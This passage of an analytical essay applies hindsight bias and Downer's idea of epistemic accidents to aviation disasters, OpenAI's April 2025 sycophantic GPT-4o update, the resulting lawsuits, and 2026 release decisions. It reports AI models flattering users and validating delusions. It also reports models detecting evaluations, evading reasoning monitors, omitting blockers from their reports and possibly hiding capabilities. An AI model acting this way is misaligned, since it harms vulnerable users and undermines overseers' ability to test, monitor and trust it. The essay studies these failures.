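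In one set of students, those who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. A false ending had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the comparisons.

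Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each statement from 1 to 7. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 4.3 among students who did not know the ending and 5.8 among those who had read that the British won. This may be why the important memo is easy to pick out after a disaster.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Fischhoff and a colleague also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips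 to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Later, these people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Witnesses at an inquiry may therefore sincerely misremember what they expected.

*Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful replication of Fischhoff's own experiments with 890 participants in 2021, and failures in 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many settings, but the exact figures from 1975 deserve less confidence. They also would not transfer to air accidents, because students who did not know the ending gave the outcomes average chances of between 6% and 44%, far higher than the chance that any particular flight will crash.

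Hindsight bias is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a warning was obvious, but not to distrust what people wrote before the accident. Boeing's 1987 alert asked airlines to look for cracks in the seam that later failed, and that request is clear without hindsight. People are also justified in changing their opinions somewhat after a crash, because it is evidence that the risk was higher than they thought. Fischhoff objects to condemning people for mistakes made in an imperfect system unless the critics also admit its weaknesses and try to improve it. This protects individuals from unfair blame, but the organization still has to improve the system.

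### Warnings, choices and caution

Defenders of the organizational argument can point to Turner's finding that people usually missed warnings before a disaster. Downer replies that before an accident there may be nothing to distinguish a warning from the many small irregularities of a working machine. This is persuasive when people lacked the knowledge to understand the warning, but not when somebody had already understood it. Downer suggests, for example, that NASA's engineers could not have known in advance which departures from the design were dangerous. That may be true of the early O-ring damage, but on the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers named both the part and the cold weather that would make it fail.

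An organization that operates a machine it doesn't fully understand has still chosen to do so, and Downer doesn't deny it. He answers that engineers never know everything, so anyone who waited for all the facts would never fly. This is a good answer to people who demand certainty, but engineers understand some machines much less than others, and Downer himself thinks this should affect the decision. He writes that regulators should have refused to approve Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, because its design had too little precedent. It flew more than twice as fast as today's airliners and needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude.

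Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years with one serious accident, near Paris in 2000. Downer calculates that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One accident is weak evidence for this, since it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. But his criticism of the regulators doesn't depend on the accident, because they knew in 1976 how little past experience applied to the design.

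This concession is important because, if regulators should have refused Concorde, an accident can be unforeseeable in its details and still result from a decision an organization should not have made. The same standard would count against the Comet, whose cabin pressure was about 50% higher than usual. Applied strictly, it might have kept jet airliners out of passenger service for years. The court that excused de Havilland did not call for such a delay.

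Instead of refusing a new machine, organizations can also expose few people to it at first, watch it closely and learn from it before they put it into full service. Downer's explanation of why flying became so safe supports this. Manufacturers kept much the same basic design for almost seventy years, flew it for an enormous number of hours, and investigated failures in great detail. They put composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Regulators assessing a new airliner therefore rely mostly on how similar aircraft have performed. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

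Downer develops this account in his later book, *Rational Accidents*. According to Penguin Random House's summary, he argues that these practices are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people think. Aviation also gained much of its knowledge from accidents, so caution reduced the number of epistemic accidents but did not eliminate them.

A small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault causes one crash in a million flights, a trial of 10,000 flights has a 1% chance of exposing it, and engineers would need about 3 million flights for a 95% chance. But small trials work better for faults that develop with age. An airline could have flown a few Comets on freight routes until they had made several times as many flights as any passenger Comet. The freight planes might well have failed first, without passengers on board. It is fairer to judge an organization by whether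 it took such precautions than by whether it foresaw the particular fault, because it could have known that a new design was likely to have some fault.

### Telling an epistemic accident from a missed warning

Downer admits that organizations could use his idea to escape blame. He offers no simple rule for deciding which accidents were epistemic, but his work suggests what investigators should look for.

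Anyone who claims that an accident was unforeseeable should be able to name the false belief behind it and point to good evidence that supported that belief before the accident. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and early reports indicated that crucial bolts were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considers this an avoidable error. Engineers already knew that the plug needed its bolts, so the accident did not overturn any theory.

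The belief must also have been well supported when the organization last decided to keep operating, not only when it designed the machine. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defenses reflected the best knowledge of earthquakes at the time of its design. He concedes in a footnote that this is arguable, and that the case is weaker if operators should reassess and rebuild plants as the science changes. Operators should at least reassess them, since a plant runs for decades and its owner can follow the research.

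Agreement among other experts counts in an organization's favor, but less if they all relied on the same test or on each other. The knowledge needed to prevent an accident was probably missing if engineers had to change their theories or invent new tests afterward, but probably available if they only had to enforce existing rules. Aloha led to both kinds of response. The FAA required new full-scale tests for widespread fatigue, but also compulsory programs to control corrosion, which Boeing's manual had already described. An accident no longer counts as unforeseeable if it repeats a mistake that engineers have already corrected. Downer says that if regulators learned that a safety test for bacteria was misleading because it used sterile soil, and then made the same mistake again, the resulting disaster would not be an epistemic accident.

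Investigators could apply a stricter check based on Fischhoff's method. They could give engineers a machine's records from before its accident, mixed with the records of similar machines that never had one, and ask which machine looked dangerous. If the engineers did no better than guessing, the supposed warning was probably not recognizable. This would be difficult for the Comet, because aircraft engineers now learn why it failed, but it could work for a recent accident if investigators did it before publishing the cause.

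## The release of OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025

To judge whether an organization should have foreseen an accident, investigators need to know what its staff believed and tested beforehand. AI developers seldom publish this, but OpenAI did on 2 May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers both the fault in the model and the decision to release the update.

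OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that shape the model's answers in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

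### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large amount of data, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much weight to give each one.

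The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

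Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. At first only the main signal counts. Three changes then each shift 15% of the total weight to signals that give the same scores as users' ratings. With any one change, the candid answer still wins by 7.55 to 5.6. With all three, the main signal has only 55% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 6.8 to 6.65. Engineers who tested each change separately would see the candid answer win every time.

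OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The technical explanation is therefore plausible but not settled.

### The review before the launch

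Testing the changes separately can't fully explain why OpenAI missed the problem, because it also evaluated the combined model before release.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Could block a launch | No failure reported |
| Tests for false statements and deception | The model's own misbehavior | Mostly tracked progress | Not reported |
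| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Informed the decision | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from using the model | Informed the decision | Some felt it was slightly off |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Informed the decision | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it. Researchers there were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

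OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked. An A/B test compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people through sycophancy would therefore also do well in the test. Like de Havilland's 18,000 pressure cycles in 1953, the A/B tests produced reassuring results partly because they shared a weakness with the product's development.

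The GPT-4o release was not an epistemic accident in Downer's sense, because people outside OpenAI had already recognized the risk that user approval rewards flattery. De Havilland could argue that hardly anyone else had recognized its mistake. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, another AI developer, which found that models of human preferences often favored convincingly written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Georgetown Law also lists public test sets for sycophancy. Those tests might not have caught a model that encouraged anger or delusions, but they show that outsiders had begun to measure the general problem.

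In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage and argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over the testers. That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight. The testers' warning was much vaguer than the engineers' warning before *Challenger*'s last launch, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel that an update is slightly off and it turns out fine. If this happens with most updates, the testers' impression was little reason to stop this one.

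The missing test is better evidence of an organizational failure. Before the launch, OpenAI knew about the risk, had a written rule against the behavior, and was adding a reward signal that could encourage it, so hindsight bias explains little of the criticism.

Georgetown Law also points to wider changes at OpenAI. In May 2024 the company dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on long-term AI safety, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These changes make a weak review less surprising, but nobody has shown that they caused this one. The existing safety tests looked mostly for malicious users, and more staff running them would not have changed that focus.

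### Two explanations from the same facts

A technical explanation might be that the update was sycophantic because its training rewarded answers that users rated highly, and users sometimes rate agreement highly. On this account, that reward and other changes together weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy, and reinforcement learning then made flattering answers more likely.

An organizational explanation would start from the review. OpenAI released a sycophantic model because it had no release test for sycophancy, a risk its staff had already discussed, and because problems with a model's personality did not formally block a launch. Some testers felt that the model was off, but the company gave more weight to good scores and to the approval of a small group of users.

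The technical explanation doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model. If OpenAI had kept it inside the company, it would still have been sycophantic, but engineers could have retrained it before it reached customers. Nor does it explain why several rounds of testing missed behavior that became clear within two days of release.

The organizational explanation leaves out why the model flattered people in the first place. Earlier updates to GPT-4o had presumably gone through a review with the same gap, so the gap can't explain why this update was so much worse. The new reward signal helps explain the difference. Sycophancy is also common in other companies' models. A group of state attorneys general raised concerns about it in a letter to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies don't share a review process, which suggests that something in how developers train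 such models encourages the behavior.

A company that had only the technical explanation might remove the new signal but later miss a different fault in the same way. If it had only the organizational explanation, it might add a test but not know what to change in training when the next update failed that test.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other evaluations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before everyone else. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would now announce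 even small updates and describe their known limitations.

These promises address the right weaknesses. The rule about blocking launches would have changed the April decision only if somebody had treated the testers' unease as a serious behavior problem. A sycophancy test would have made that much easier, because OpenAI could have weighed its result against the good scores.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promises in later releases. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. No independent check seems to have appeared since. Outsiders can read release notes to see whether they list limitations, but they can't see whether OpenAI is keeping its most important promise, because a launch that it blocks internally may leave no public trace. To check that promise,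 someone would need the sycophancy test results for each release, the limit OpenAI had set beforehand, and a record of what it did when a model exceeded the limit.

The later evidence is indirect. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) reports that OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026 because of sycophancy. If that was the reason, restoring the older version in April 2025 had not solved the problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 eight states accused OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. This is an allegation, and it covers much more than sycophancy.

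### What is known about harm

The update was available for about five days, but OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law collected some of the answers users reported. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user reported that, after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted the user was a messenger from God.

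These reports show dangerous answers, but not how many people acted on them. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behavior, but its account gives no estimate of injuries. Nobody seems to have published a count. Making one would be difficult because the older version could also be sycophantic, so researchers would have to compare what happened to users of the two versions.

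Lawsuits about ChatGPT allege much worse harm over longer periods. Fortune (2025) reported on seven suits, filed for six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One of the survivors, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%.

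The April update can't explain all of these cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, and a Lebanese teenager whose family is also suing died in April 2026. Plaintiffs in such cases have to show that ChatGPT's more lasting behavior contributed to the deaths. OpenAI's account of its five-day mistake helps them show that the company knew sycophancy was a risk, but it is not evidence of what happened in any particular conversation.

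### Defective design and negligent release in court

Many of the lawsuits combine two kinds of claim. To prove strict liability for a design defect, a plaintiff has to show that a product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused harm, but not that the company was careless. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Strict liability is closer to a technical explanation because it concerns the product, while negligence is closer to a finding of organizational failure because it concerns the company's conduct.

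Florida claims both defective design and negligence in the suit it filed on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It argues that the design is defective because ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, the risks outweigh the benefits, and OpenAI could have built a safer one. It alleges that OpenAI was negligent in failing to test ChatGPT adequately. It also alleges gross negligence, saying that the company ignored its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

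The design defect and negligence claims overlap. Florida's examples of a safer "design" include listening to scientists who recommended safety testing and not dissolving safety research teams, which are decisions about how to run a company. Its negligence claim includes a duty to design a safe product. In the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* lists design defect twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence. In the Brooks case, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) calls GPT-4o defective and also blames Altman for directing its design and deployment. Lawyers have good reason to plead both claims, since they can lose one and still win on the other.

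Florida and OpenAI also disagree about whether the sycophancy was a mistake. Florida calls it a feature designed to draw users into longer conversations and produce more training data and income. OpenAI says the April update's behavior was unintended. The quick rollback is some evidence for OpenAI's account, because a company that wanted this much flattery would probably have kept it longer, though OpenAI could still have wanted a milder form. If Florida is right, a better release test would not have helped much, because OpenAI would have been testing for something it wanted.

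Whether a safer design was available would be unusually easy to answer for the April update, because OpenAI already had the previous version and went back to it. The question is harder for GPT-4o as a whole. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no programmer writes a model's particular answers, so it may be difficult to say which part of the design was defective. Plaintiffs can try to avoid this problem by challenging choices people did make, such as the reward signals, the memory feature or the lack of safeguards.

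OpenAI's main answer to the design claims is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the courts agree, strict product liability would not apply. Negligence depends less on this distinction, though a California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta in 2023 because it considered Facebook more like a service. Other courts have considered each feature separately. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let design claims proceed against Character Technologies, another chatbot company. According to National Law Review, the decision treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned specific design features, while Mondaq describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

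OpenAI has contested the negligence claims in at least one suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically one describes the danger, as with Dobbe's standard for known malfunctions. OpenAI may not have been able to predict one user's crime, but it could predict that a sycophantic model would sometimes encourage people with dangerous ideas. Plaintiffs would still have to show that better testing would have changed the release and that the change would have prevented the harm.

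The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 mainly make a third kind of claim. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users. A company can be liable for false statements about safety even if it did not release the product carelessly. When a coalition of states opened an investigation that June, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI took the concerns seriously and was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

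The rulings so far have been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a similar case in state court was not reason enough to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In California, a February order coordinated the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December these suits numbered 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI was negligent in releasing it. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal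 records, which might show who approved the April 2025 update and what the testers wrote about it.

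## Releasing AI models whose safety cannot yet be verified

OpenAI could have tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy, because outside researchers had already published tests for it. Newer models pose some graver risks for which no available test can show whether a model is safe. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even without such a test, an organization can decide not to release a model, or to release it to only a few users. This is a reply to defenders of technical explanations, who can argue that releasing such a model is not an organizational failure because no organization can choose a test that does not exist. Developers and governments had to make such release decisions repeatedly in 2026.

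### Why passing a test is not verification

To verify that a model is safe, a developer would need conclusive evidence that it will not cause serious harm in actual use. Current evaluations fall well short of this because they only sample the model's behavior, by giving it a set of tasks or conversations and recording what it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a model in 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of giving no dangerous answers in the test. If people hold 100 million conversations with the model a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Testing more conversations without finding a dangerous answer would lower the rate that can't be ruled out, but only if the test conversations resemble the real ones.

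Real use also includes situations that the testers never thought of. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company says some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also says a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, which a Comet cabin in the tank could not do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't notice the test. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 1%. But if a misaligned model recognizes the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the probability only to about 4.2%.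 Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognizes it again.

Training can cause a similar problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

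Tests of what a model can do are easier to interpret than tests of what it would do, but they become less informative once models score near the top. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models had reached the top of most of the tests of autonomy, so the conclusion about their capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

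Some governance proposals would require a company to make a safety case before deploying a model, arguing that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors will fall back on unprincipled judgments and that companies under pressure will carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

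### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

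This was a fairly light review. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR could agree that the risk was low while rejecting most of the evidence for it, because a model that can't carry out a plan to escape human control is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. METR therefore didn't need to know whether the models were aligned. This reasoning could fail if a model hid its abilities, and Anthropic concedes in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

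The inference also gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the risk from the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 low partly because their capabilities were limited. A year later, limited capabilities gave less support for that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

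METR's findings show that Anthropic was relying on its models being weak, without a dependable way to notice when they no longer were. The findings don't show that using or selling the July models was an organizational failure. Such a failure would be much easier to establish if Anthropic later kept releasing stronger models on the same argument.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

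METR can't stop a release either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Better access and more staff could address some of this criticism, but they wouldn't give METR a veto.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with similar gaps in its evidence. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

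OpenAI disclosed more in the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. The new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These disclosures make the alignment scores less reassuring. When a new model recognizes tests more often than the old one, an equal score is weaker evidence that it will behave as well outside them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch some of what tests miss, but the same model could sometimes get past them.

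Since OpenAI had recorded these weaknesses, it would have trouble calling a later accident of this kind epistemic. Like the British boards in March 1954, it knew there was a question it couldn't answer. That didn't automatically make the release wrong. People were already using GPT-6 Astra, so the decision depended on how much danger the new version added. The reported scores don't suggest a large increase, though they are less informative than scores from a model that treated every test as real use.

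### Decisions to hold back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

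This is good evidence for the reply. Anthropic held back because it was not satisfied with its own standards, even though it had no test showing that its next model would be dangerous. A company can evidently wait without such a test.

Waiting may not achieve much, however. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims could be true, since a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

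The forecast also measures only time, whereas Anthropic wanted better security and alignment. Six weeks could be enough to close particular gaps in security. Improvements in alignment will be harder to confirm, because the company will probably be no more able to verify alignment in January than in November. A tank test could show within months whether the Comet was safe, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop a convincing test of alignment. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.

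A company that withholds a model from the public can also still use it in its own research. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own, so pausing general release does little against that danger. The pause makes more sense against misuse, such as a customer planning a cyberattack, and misuse was Anthropic's reason for it.

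Anthropic took a smaller step on internal use. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

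These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and nobody can check those yet. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy abandons its earlier commitment to slow down or stop, even if others don't, when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the old commitment, the lack of a good test would have been a reason to stop. Anthropic can still stop under the new policy, as it did in November, but outsiders can't tell in advance how much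 doubt would lead it to do so.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

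Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and can't recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI replaced its faulty GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes weights therefore has more reason to verify that a model is safe before release, but no better way to do so. Removing dangerous knowledge is one of the few precautions it can take without verifying the model's goals. This is useful, but at 81% it left most of the ability in place.

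### When a government decides

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, overruling the company's decision to operate them. The models returned on 1 July. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) counts twenty days off the market and notes that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to top models, and had said it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as licensing.

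The Commerce Department shares responsibility for the models' return to the market, as the Air Registration Board did for the Comet. It designed neither the models nor Anthropic's evaluations, but it had shown that it could take the models off the market, so letting them return was also a decision.

A government cannot verify that a model is safe any better than the companies can. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested judgments are unavoidable given the current science, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

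Contested judgments are easier to defend when the government explains them. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The June withdrawal shows that a government can reverse a release within weeks, but without knowing the government's reasons, it is hard to say whether withdrawing the models was right or whether they were any safer when they returned.

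### The case for releasing anyway

The simplest argument for release is that AI will do a great deal of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, long delays will lead to preventable deaths. But this is a stronger argument for building the technology than for releasing a particular model on a particular date, and Amodei himself calls building it too fast "reckless". Medical researchers could also get many of the benefits from a limited release.

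Others worry that AI development would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. The prediction about investors is speculative, and the argument applies to halting the whole industry, not to one company holding back one model.

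Developers can also learn from use. Evaluations sample too little behavior to expose rare faults, whereas millions of users expose them quickly, as they did with GPT-4o. Anthropic similarly argues in its risk report that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the newer ones unlikely. This experience is evidence, but it is weakest when a new model differs sharply from the old ones, and Anthropic warns of sudden changes in the same report. Learning from use also requires that people notice the fault and survive it, so it is a reasonable way to find out that a chatbot flatters people, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

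Competition is the hardest of these reasons to answer. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. On competition between countries, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If a less careful rival would release an equally capable model a few months later, a company that holds back loses its customers and delays the risk to the public by only those months.

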